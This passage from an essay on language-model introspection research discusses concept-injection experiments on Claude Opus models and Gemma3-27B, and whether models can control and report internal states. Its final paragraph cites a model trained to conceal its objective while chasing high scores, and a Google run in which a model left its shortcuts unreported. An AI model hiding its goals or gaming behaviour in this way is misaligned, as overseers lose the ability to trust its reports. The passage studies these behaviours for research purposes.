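Opus 4.1 could strengthen the representation of a word on request, yet at the best setting it detected an injected concept only about a fifth of the time. Across the Claude models, the two abilities tended to vary in opposite directions. Older and less capable models usually had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think", whereas Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at detecting injected concepts. This is good evidence that Lindsey's tests of control and of reportability measure different abilities. It is weaker evidence about the features themselves, since the larger gap in older models may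 partly come from a tendency to say the word.

Reportability also divides into separate abilities. Opus 4.1 detected injections best when Lindsey added them about two thirds of the way through the network's layers. In the experiment on whether the model had meant to say a word, injections worked best slightly past the middle and had no effect at the two-thirds point. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that in Gemma3-27B, detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely different mechanisms. A model might therefore report correctly that something is influencing it but be wrong about what it is.

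All of these separations concern planted words. For goals, the closest case is the model that concealed its objective, which pursued high scores but reported almost none of the behaviour that served them. Its reports differed from its behaviour because researchers had trained it that way. The Google run is more informative because nobody intended to teach that model to leave its shortcuts unmentioned, but the evidence that it had a goal is weaker. A convincing dissociation would need one model with an independently established goal, and tests of whether it can report that goal, pursue it under load and give it up when told to.
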